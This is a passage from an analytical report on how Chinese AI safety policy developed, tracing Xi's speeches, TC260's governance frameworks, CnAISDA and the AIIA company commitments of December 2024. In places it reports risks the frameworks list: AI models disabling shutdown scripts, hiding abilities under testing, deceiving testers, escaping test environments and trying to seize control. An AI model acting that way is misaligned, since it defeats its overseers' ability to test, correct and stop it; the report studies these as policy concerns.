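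MIRI's quotation also omits part of Xi's sentence. Between his references to the speed of AI and the loss of control, Xi called for oversight that the official English translation describes as "precise and effective". The Chinese is closer to judging precisely how far regulation should go, so an official could cite it against a rule that was too strict as easily as against one that was too weak.

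Arcesati found a better clue to Xi's concerns in another phrase, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise inside the technology, for example when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend or foresee. Secondary risks come from its use and its effects on society, such as fraud or lost jobs. Xi did not explain the terms, but he asked his audience to take both kinds of risk seriously. Arcesati thought this could mean that Xi had become more worried about unpredictable AI systems. The category of inherent risks would add little to a policy concerned only with what chatbots say or who misuses them.

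Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed to where Xi placed the phrase. Leaders, she says, used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. The April 2025 readout, which raises risk in the fifth of its six paragraphs, fits her description fairly well. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. In her view, officials could treat model safety as a distant problem and regulate only applications while the models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to address other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

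Her explanation fits the occasion. Fortune (2026) reports that China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xi was also celebrating the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and he addressed his proposals to "the whole international community". On China's own rules, he said only that the country was continuously improving them. His firm, quantified promises were about spreading AI, with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

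The remark about loss of control was also less prominent than the attention it received abroad would suggest. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the speech in several long paragraphs that keep the words about human control but omit loss of control. The January readout had done the same. Summaries have to omit something, and the full text was public this time, but officials evidently did not think they had to repeat the remark.

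Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China nevertheless expected consequences at home. She thought Xi had made it very clear that AI regulation had become more important within the government. In the near term, she thought this would probably lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release. Arcesati wrote that it remained to be seen whether the speech would lead to faster safety research or tighter control of the industry.

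### How the readings of April 2025 held up

Fifteen months after Singer wrote that action was imminent, Schaefer was still predicting that rules would tighten. Lu observed at the time that China imposed only "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which companies build their products. The main legal step in between was the planned amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, which gives Singer's view some support because it came within six months of the study session. But plans for AI legislation predated the speech, and the Five-Year Plan later endorsed letting regulators wait for concrete risks before acting.

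Wagner and Zhou's reading therefore fits the first year best. Leaders repeated the April language at home and abroad, while officials continued work they had already planned. Toner was right that the message had stayed the same up to that point, but that description became less accurate once Xi began to speak of loss of control. Singer saw where the rhetoric was heading earlier than the others but expected the rules too soon. If the tests and release limits Schaefer predicted arrive in the next year or two, his reading will look better, although officials may by then also be responding to the speeches of 2026.

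### What companies could take from the safety passages

These statements contain far more about building and selling AI than about restraint, and the state also backs growth with money. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes how subsidies and government purchasing make it cheaper for companies to go along with the state's aims than to ignore them. The Ministry of Finance has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent advantage when public bodies compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. In his remarks about risk, Xi offered companies no comparable reward for testing their models more thoroughly or postponing a launch.

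The two aims conflict most directly over open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot withdraw these models after publishing them or see how people use them, which makes monitoring and emergency response much harder. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source at WAIC, in the first of his four points. Schaefer took this to mean that China was not ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns, partly because free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. The Five-Year Plan does not rule out companies keeping their best models closed, according to Chorzempa, but a company that did so would have trouble presenting the choice as something Xi had asked for.

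Safety work is easier to justify when it does not slow a company down. An executive can defend a testing team by citing Ding's comparison with brakes or, more practically, the prospect of stricter checks before release. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference, noted that companies interpret the officials' careful language and may benefit from aligning with it. A company can do so with little effort by signing a pledge and showing some evidence of testing. It would give up much more by promising to stop developing a model that proved too dangerous, and no leader had asked for such a promise.

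Companies also could not be sure what the tests would look for. In September 2026 Chen Yixin published another essay that listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he was concerned about hostile uses of AI that could harm institutions and ideology or expose weaknesses in critical systems. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discusses the essay alongside Beijing's refusal of American appeals for a slower pace. Two months after Xi spoke of loss of control, his minister was using *anquan* largely in its older sense of protecting the state. A company that had spent its safety budget on filtering political content could reasonably think it had done what the leadership wanted.

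## How leadership phrases pass through ministries, standards bodies and experts

Chinese leaders have said little about what AI developers should do. Most of the detail comes from the standards committee TC260, which has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The prefaces show which of the leaders' phrases the drafters had in mind, so readers can see how much the drafters had to add in the rest of the text.

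### Three editions of one framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum called for oversight of AI safety. Work on the framework was most likely well under way before the plenum in July, with Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 as its basis. TC260 credits the initiative and never mentions the plenum, though an official body has little reason to conceal a link with a Central Committee decision. TC260 may also have been thinking of foreign readers. It published an English version for them, and they would have more use for a diplomatic initiative than for a Party decision.

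The drafters divided the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. The inherent risks include poisoned training data, outputs nobody can explain, and attacks that cause a model to make errors. The risks of use range from leaked secrets to help with building biological or chemical weapons. The last risk listed is that AI may one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

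In one of the ten governance measures, TC260 wanted officials to support industry associations in writing self-regulation conventions "that exceed regulatory requirements". Three months later, AIIA published the commitments that companies signed. The measure is a much closer official precedent for that pledge than anything in the plenum decision, although it came from CAC's side of the state and the pledge came from MIIT's.

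In September 2025 TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, issued the second edition. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covered large-scale dangers in much more depth. Its drafters warned that terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They suggested guarding against loss of control by having people make the final decision at critical stages and by having "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They also proposed grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, so two signatories of the December 2024 commitments also helped write the state's advice to developers.

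This second edition came five months after Xi's study session on AI. Officials still attributed it, like the first, to the 2023 initiative, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the third edition's release notice on the state news agency's website.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the first edition to borrow openly from the leadership's language. It was published on 14 September 2026, two months after Xi's speech at WAIC, and its preface begins with a sentence copied almost whole from that speech. The framework describes its purpose as finding the right answers to the four "questions of the times" Xi had put to his audience, one of which was how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. Under the heading of preventing loss of control, it repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, followed by his words about keeping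 AI under human control.

The document's technical content must have come from elsewhere, because Xi had said nothing so specific. The document describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. Much of the document was presumably written before Xi spoke, since it runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English and has an appendix on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

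None of the editions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the third as a benchmark when they supervise products. Experience with the first edition supports this view. Four months after publishing it, TC260 released a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second edition came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this record that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, despite its English translation and diplomatic origins. They also note that CAC released the second edition at its own cybersecurity week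 instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly.

### Where Xi's emergency language came from

Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is a good test of how ideas move because it is specific enough to trace. Two of its forerunners, both pointed out by Wagner and Zhou, are the 2021 ethical norms, which were only guidance, and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, in which the Central Committee and the State Council tell officials how to prepare for disasters of all kinds.

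TC260 also asked for continuous tracking of vulnerabilities and safety incidents, a system for sharing threat information, and emergency plans with regular drills in the first edition of its framework, seven months before the study session. It advised AI service providers to monitor risks in real time and report incidents promptly to the authorities. Early warning was the least developed of the three ideas, though sharing threat information would serve part of the same purpose.

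On 18 December 2024, TC260 followed with a more detailed text, a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Public comments were due by the end of the month. So the committee was already working out how to classify and grade incidents two months before the national plan and four months before Xi's remarks.

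The final version came out on 22 September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that it sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. Providers rank an incident partly by the importance of the affected service and data and partly by business losses. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that the guide covers management measures and technical methods for responding to incidents.

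TC260's September guide already existed as a draft in December, before Xi's April speech, so the work did not begin on his order. Xi adopted measures that specialists and emergency planners had already developed, and the wording was common in official writing about other hazards, such as biosafety. His speech may still have helped the guide through its last stages or changed its contents, but only a comparison of the draft with the final version could show whether it did.

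On 25 April 2025, the day of the study session, two state agencies, SAMR and SAC, issued the national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Officials cannot have written it in response to the speech Xi gave that day, so this is another case where coinciding dates could wrongly suggest influence.

The guide is also narrower than Xi's language. It covers generative AI services, so a model that deceived its testers in a laboratory before release would seem to fall outside it. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasises content in its title but notes that the guide also addresses cyberattacks. The guide has a lower formal status than a standard, although people often call it one. It belongs to a series that TC260's secretariat describes as technical documents related to standards, which publicise existing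 rules and offer practical guidance.

The revised Cybersecurity Law has far more legal force but much less content. The legislature's Standing Committee passed the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The word for oversight is *jianguan*, as in the plenum clause, and "risk monitoring" is close to Xi's phrase of April 2025. The lawmakers could have taken their language from either source or from common official usage. The article does not require developers to test models or report accidents.

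Xi's endorsement raised the standing of these ideas. In 2024, emergency response was the seventh of ten governance measures in TC260's framework. Two years later it was part of a governing principle, in Xi's words. An official who wants money or staff for incident reporting can now quote the general secretary, which strengthens the request considerably even if Xi did not invent the policy.

### Terms that Xi may have taken from TC260

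Two other expressions, the "inherent" and "secondary" risks in Xi's WAIC speech of July 2026, seem to have passed up from TC260 to Xi. TC260 had used "inherent" for one of its two main classes of risk since 2024. Wen says the second edition of its framework, in 2025, added a class of "derivative" risks, such as threats to employment. Xi's translators rendered the Chinese word, 衍生, as "secondary", and TC260's own translators used both "derivative" and "secondary" in the third edition.

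Xi's speechwriters could have taken the two terms from TC260 or from wider specialist usage, but either way the terms already had a technical meaning. In the third edition, TC260 classes a model's refusal to obey instructions and its deception of testers as inherent risks. It classes AI's escape from human control and effects on society, the environment and ethics as derivative risks. On that reading, both of Xi's categories can include the dangers that most worry safety researchers. But TC260 published this edition after his speech, so it shows how a standards body interprets the terms, not what Xi meant by them.

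Loss of control has a similar history. In 2024 TC260 described machines that try to take power from people, and in 2025 it suggested countermeasures. Xi mentioned loss of control of AI in July 2026. The committee did not need his permission to discuss the subject. It is harder to say whether its work influenced him, because diplomats and scientists were raising the same danger.

### How Chinese experts built CnAISDA

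The founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, shows more clearly how individuals moved ideas between foreign forums and the Chinese government. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which Chinese scientists and officials attended. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of founding one in China, in a discussion prompted by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. The plenum's decision a month later did not mention an institute, but according to Singer and colleagues, some people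 took it as a sign that the top leaders might regard the safety of the most advanced AI as a priority.

Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up competing institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had already announced his own safety network, gave a talk at the United Nations in September 2024. One of his slides named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the body that eventually emerged.

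CnAISDA was launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its founders made it a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one to lead. Canada, France and India had chosen similar structures. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT, one of them CAICT. In mid-2025 the network appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and tested models itself. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English and gave an address and telephone number at Tsinghua.

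CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, a compromise between two audiences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the network's best-known advocate, said it had government support but did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning body. At CnAISDA's WAIC session in July 2025, where CAICT led the release of the revised company commitments, the head of an NDRC centre gave one of the opening speeches. This is consistent with their guess but far from proving it.

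The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad, and the plenum made it easier to defend in China. The founders then designed the institute so that it would not offend any of the Chinese institutions already working in the field.

### How far the experts' ideas reached

Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI two months after the Paris launch. Singer and colleagues saw signs in his speech that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership, and the readout resembles that group's papers in places. In the document it presented in Paris, the group asked for ways to monitor the most advanced AI systems, early warning about those that might cause a catastrophe, and the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. Xi's list also includes monitoring and early warning.

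But the first TC260 framework and the draft emergency guide are at least as close to Xi's wording, especially on emergency response. Xi may have got these ideas from the experts, or he may have got them through CAC or the emergency planners. They could also have come from several of these sources, since many people work on leaders' speeches.

The Paris document also shows how a demand can weaken on its way into Chinese policy. In the English version, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in the Chinese version it calls only for early warning. Both versions call for scientific agreement on red lines. Xi's later readout includes early warning but omits thresholds, red lines and any mention of catastrophe.

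Singer also suggests that Xi may have borrowed from a statement by an international group of scientists when he described AI as an international public good at the April 2025 session. The source was probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants declared in Venice in September 2024 that AI safety was a global public good.

The echo seems faint to me of necessity, because the two phrases make different claims.

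The scientists meant that every country gains when AI is safe, so countries should share the work of making it safe. Xi meant AI itself and who gets to benefit from it. In July 2026 he called China a provider of international public goods in AI, citing a UN resolution on building countries' AI capacity, plans for international cooperation and the new organisation in Shanghai.

If Xi borrowed the phrase "global public good" from the scientists' international statement, Chinese scholars may have helped to put it there. Two of the four founders of the dialogues, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, are Chinese, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from 清华大学智能产业研究院, Zhang's institute at Tsinghua. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, several Chinese institutions published a paper that described AI safety as a global public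 good. Its lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council.

Xue's career makes it hard to separate Party directives from foreign models. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, and their demand for human control reappeared in Xi's 2023 initiative. Xue also signed two of the first three statements from the international dialogues and became a leading figure in CnAISDA. After Xi's speech in July 2026, state television invited Xue to explain it, along with the director of CAICT's AI institute and the NDRC official who had spoken at CnAISDA's session a year earlier. A company may therefore receive an instruction from Xi that began years earlier as a professor's idea, developed partly in conversation with foreigners.

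The leadership still decides which ideas gain authority. It accepted human control and emergency response, which any government could easily support. It has not taken up red lines or thresholds, which might one day require a Chinese company to stop work on a model. The December 2024 commitments could therefore have a political motive even if their wording and content came from abroad.

### Where the chain breaks

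No agency controls every step between a leader's speech and a company's conduct. CAC shapes the TC260 frameworks, while MIIT has its own plans for AI standards and its own experts. In January 2026, four months after TC260's second edition, CAICT wrote in a report on AI safety governance that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action, and offered to supply one drawing on its own earlier work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets TC260's yearly updates as CAC's way of keeping its influence.

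The rivalry between MIIT and CAC has limits. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the official plan for AI standards, also bears the name of the Party's central cyberspace office, which is CAC under another title. Institutes under both MIIT and CAC helped TC260 draft a guide to the safe use of AI in January 2026, as did Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business. Competition is more likely to produce overlapping documents than open conflict. A company can then choose the text that suits it best, and AIIA can promote a pledge without waiting for CAC.

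At WAIC in July 2026, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. One of its eight parts covers joint work on safety governance. Geopolitechs expected the new world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main representative on AI safety. If that happens, the experts who built CnAISDA will have to find a place in a larger body with many other purposes.

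Enforcement is another weak point. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. He also wanted better coordination where AI safety overlaps with data security and privacy. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Li spoke as if this system already existed, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's account of the missing tests.

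Even standards that are more formal may have limited effect. The American translators of the April 2025 national standard on generative AI doubted that officials could enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

China also has no national AI law that would turn the framework's advice into general duties. The state still issues binding rules product by product, as with the interim measures on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026. In 2024, TC260 suggested that the authorities register the most advanced models, those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gave no figure. None of the three editions of official advice on loss of control specifies when, if ever, the state would require a developer to stop.

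## How the December 2024 commitments were organised and timed

### The announcement and the signatories

The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates its English copy to 1 December, probably as a placeholder because the exact day was unknown. Both dates fall between the July plenum and the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so the discrepancy matters little.

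Six of the seventeen signatories came from the largest technology groups: Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, and Volcano Engine, the cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were young companies developing large language models, and Zhipu was the only one of the seventeen that had also signed the Seoul commitments. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm had become known during an earlier wave of AI. The others were the security company 360, the state-owned telephone operator China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of its rival China Telecom.

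AIIA called these the first companies to sign, so it presumably expected others to follow. The most notable companies that did not sign were the start-ups Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest, whose chief executives had all discussed AI safety at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Concordia AI reports that Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs because both could cause human extinction, while Moonshot's mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Concern about extreme risks therefore does not reliably predict who signed. It would be useful to know whether AIIA invited these companies, because if they refused without consequences, the pledge was voluntary in practice.

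Singer writes that AIIA led the work on the commitments and CAICT announced them. He infers MIIT's "implicit backing" from the ministry's ties to both organisations, but he doesn't mention a ministry order. Neither he nor Concordia AI says who drafted the commitments.

CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than twelve weeks after the launch, on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods of assessing risk. To explain what it wanted, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the two American companies handle dangerous capabilities.

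### CAICT's hold on companies

CAICT can help companies that cooperate, but it can't fine a company or take its chatbot offline. With AIIA, it tests and certifies products ranging from AI development software to facial-recognition turnstiles. Certification can improve sales. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) study of China's first AI rules, it also gives companies a sense of where regulation is heading, though it does not fully protect them from the law.

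CAICT also learns a lot about the companies this way. The first round of its AI Safety Benchmark, in spring 2024, covered eight models, including models from Alibaba, Zhipu, 360 and SenseTime, which all signed the commitments in December, and one from Baichuan, which did not. CAICT published the scores without names, so it knew more about each model's weaknesses than the public or competitors did.

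Technical standards give companies another reason to stay on good terms with MIIT, the ministry that oversees CAICT. In December 2024, the same month as the commitments, MIIT set up a technical committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. By March 2025 the committee had drafted a plan for standards on subjects including the security of data, algorithms and models, and it hoped to finish most of them within two or three years. A company that signed the commitments could expect MIIT to begin writing standards on much the same subjects, and would want to take part in writing them.

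China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that ten of the seventeen signatories had input into the generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025. Those standards came from CAC's side of the state and dealt partly with political content. Sample test questions, marketed in 2024 as a supplement to them, checked whether a model would identify advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. These companies were therefore helping to write censorship rules while promising to manage risks under a separate text from MIIT's side.

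CAICT made its own case for voluntary commitments in its December 2024 report on AI risk. It argued that laws take a long time to make and usually lag behind technology, whereas industry norms, guides and technical tools can respond sooner. It added that industry bodies could work across borders in ways that national regulators could not, for example by running joint tests with foreign counterparts and taking part in unofficial dialogues. The argument is reasonable, though it also supports a larger role for CAICT and AIIA. If CAICT believed it, it would probably not have needed a Central Committee decision to think of a pledge.

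### The pledges of 2019 and 2020

AIIA had written pledges before, and one of them came out of a confrontation between the Party and ByteDance. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his news app, Jinri Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief because its algorithm gave readers what interested them. The *People's Daily* soon replied that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles on consecutive days, ending with a call for companies to discipline themselves and for the government to improve the rules. In April 2018 CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

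In early 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, CAC charged AIIA with creating a committee to examine AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, which drafted a pledge for companies to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems, and by 2020 AIIA was offering a certificate based on those for news apps. For deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI), the committee asked companies to submit descriptions of software for making or detecting them, and began developing tests for the detectors.

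Binding rules followed on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023. The committee's pledge, standards and certificates had been, in the study's words, "a rough sketch" of the rules on algorithms. It is less clear how much of the final text came from the committee. The committee also let CAC officials get to know the technology.

AIIA also drafted a pledge for the whole AI industry and released it for comment on 31 May 2019. It included the familiar phrase "secure/safe and controllable", but New America's *Translation* (2019) describes its contents as relatively general. It is therefore a less useful precedent than the committee's work on algorithms, where one can trace a particular concern from a pledge to a certificate and then to a regulation.

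This history gave companies a good reason to sign in 2024, since they could expect to see future rules early and perhaps influence them. They had also seen more recently that CAC would listen to objections. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), CAC proposed in April 2023 that developers of generative AI guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in articles and at round tables, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, three months later, was milder and reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

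But the earlier pledge on algorithms followed a clearer political signal. The Party's newspaper had identified a practice and an obvious culprit, and CAC had punished that company before giving AIIA a specific task. In 2024 the Central Committee published twelve characters that named no company, practice or agency. No comparable assignment to AIIA has come to light, and this time the work fell within MIIT's part of the state rather than CAC's. AIIA's record therefore helps explain why companies accepted the pledge, but not why AIIA offered it to them.

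### The dates and what they fit

The main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhipu's chief executive signs a scientists' statement in Beijing; CAICT and Concordia AI invite examples of good practice | |
| 21 May 2024 | Zhipu and fifteen other companies join the Seoul commitments | about two months |
| 21 July 2024 | The Party publishes the plenum decision | 61 |
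| 9 September 2024 | TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework | 50 |
| 24 December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign AIIA's commitments | 106 |
| 7 February 2025 | The British government adds MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list | 45 |
| 10 February 2025 | The Paris AI summit opens | 3 |

If the plenum prompted the commitments, AIIA should have begun work after July, and somebody involved should have cited the decision as a reason. AIIA had 156 days, which was ample time to draft about a page of promises and get seventeen companies to approve it. CAICT also referred to the plenum clause twice in its December report. One passage connected the clause with improving the rules and with "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎监管), a stock phrase for regulation that gives a new industry room to grow. A voluntary pledge fits that reading of the clause well.

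Yet AIIA did not mention the plenum in the commitments, though other institutions were citing it at the time. In the same month, researchers at a think tank close to the national security authorities argued that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum decision had included it, Concordia AI reports. Citing the plenum has no downside for a Chinese author and usually helps, so its absence is some evidence against a direct order, unless AIIA was writing mainly for foreigners.

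There are signs that the commitments were also meant for an international audience. In the preamble, AIIA described self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community", which suggests that the text was meant to do more than carry out a domestic reform. The timing fits too, since the Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and AIIA released its commitments 48 days before the summit opened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government backed CnAISDA, a network that made its debut in Paris, mainly to take part in global discussions. CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and may have had the same motive for the pledge.

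CAICT knew the Seoul text, since its December report describes the promises companies made there to disclose how they manage the risks of their most advanced models, set risk thresholds, and pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. But the report also covers the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American companies, which predated Seoul and had sixteen signatories by November 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says only that the Chinese commitments largely mirror "global industry promises". This looser description may be better, because several sets of promises about testing and transparency were in circulation by the end of 2024, and AIIA could have borrowed from any of them.

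The preparations inside CAICT and AIIA are the best evidence for the explanation that officials and experts in the middle took the initiative. In December 2023, CAICT began setting up a safety governance committee within AIIA and published what it called an AI risk management system. The call for good practice in March 2024 covered red-teaming, security controls, and policies like Anthropic's that tie the development of stronger models to safety conditions. The safety benchmark followed in April. So before the Seoul summit, and well before the plenum, CAICT was already asking companies about much of what they would later promise.

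Even these preparations do not show where the idea came from. CAICT began setting up its committee a month after the Bletchley summit, which suggests foreign influence, but also two months after Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests influence from China's leadership. Either the Seoul summit or the plenum could still have prompted CAICT to turn its existing interest into a document for companies to sign.

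### Why companies signed at home after staying away from Seoul

The companies' own behaviour is a better test than CAICT's. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the Seoul commitments, quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the need for safety measures that align AI with human values. It also quotes praise from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi, and the head of Concordia AI. Since well-connected people in China publicly praised the commitments on the day they came out, the Chinese AI industry must have known about them.

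Singer does not say which Chinese companies the Seoul organisers approached before the summit, or how the companies responded. He warns that the small number of Chinese signatures did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Seven months after the summit, sixteen Chinese companies that had not signed in Seoul joined Zhipu in signing AIIA's text.

A supporter of the directive explanation could plausibly argue that the July plenum is why companies that had hesitated in May were ready to make commitments in December. In May, a Chinese company could not be sure how officials at home would view a promise about AI safety to the British and South Korean governments. After July, the Central Committee itself had called for AI safety, so a company that made such a promise was clearly acting in line with Party policy.

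But other things had changed too. AIIA was a domestic body that tested the companies' products and had links to a ministry, so refusing its request might have seemed less wise than ignoring a foreign invitation. AIIA also asked for less, leaving out the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were intolerable. And the companies had more time. The Seoul summit's organisers had approached them shortly before the event, when a large company might well have struggled to get its lawyers to approve a new kind of international promise.

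The February 2025 additions help to separate these possibilities. MLex (2025) reports that the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list three days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. Both Chinese companies had signed AIIA's text 45 days earlier. By joining the Seoul list, they also accepted the promise that AIIA had left out, so it was possible for a Chinese company to make that promise. The order of their signatures matches Singer's view that China tends to launch a domestic version of an international effort before joining the international one.

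However, fourteen of AIIA's signatories stayed off the Seoul list, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. In late January, Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris. The plenum decision applied to all of them equally. If uncertainty about the Party's attitude had been their main reason for not signing in May, more than two would probably have joined once that uncertainty was gone. The large companies were more likely deterred by the contents of the Seoul text and its foreign sponsors.

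Zhipu's case also counts against the directive explanation. The company signed in Seoul 61 days before the Party published the plenum decision, so a Chinese company did not need the Central Committee's words to make a promise about extreme risks. But Zhipu is only one start-up, and its chief executive had already signed the scientists' statement in March. Companies whose leaders had less personal interest in the issue may have needed more encouragement from Beijing.

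On balance, the companies' choices suggest that it mattered who was asking, but they do not show why AIIA asked when it did. The plenum may have mattered more to CAICT, which had to justify the project to a ministry, than to the companies, which mainly had to decide whether to refuse CAICT.

### Cycles of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan offer another way to think about the timing. They argue that since 2017 the Party has tightened its control over AI when it felt technologically strong and loosened it when it felt vulnerable. Until 2025, the economy pushed policy in the same direction, because only a growing economy could absorb the cost of strict rules.

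One analysis divides the period into four eras. In the first, which lasted until early 2020, the state invested heavily and regulated little. In the second, it cracked down on technology companies while Chinese firms led the world in face recognition and the economy was recovering strongly from the first pandemic lockdown, with growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021. The third began in November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT ended China's confidence. Growth had fallen to about 3 per cent that year, and new American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. The leadership began to relax its rules so that Chinese developers could catch up, and influence over AI policy shifted from CAC to the NDRC, the economic planning body. The fourth began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored China's confidence while the economy remained weak.

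Singer and Sheehan place the plenum clause in the catch-up era and the December commitments in the era that began with R1. (They count sixteen signatories, one fewer than AIIA lists.) The second placement is doubtful because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four weeks after the companies signed, so its success can't have prompted the commitments. A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, because they also say that Chinese AI had regained considerable momentum by the end of 2024, thanks partly to open-source models from Alibaba and Tencent.

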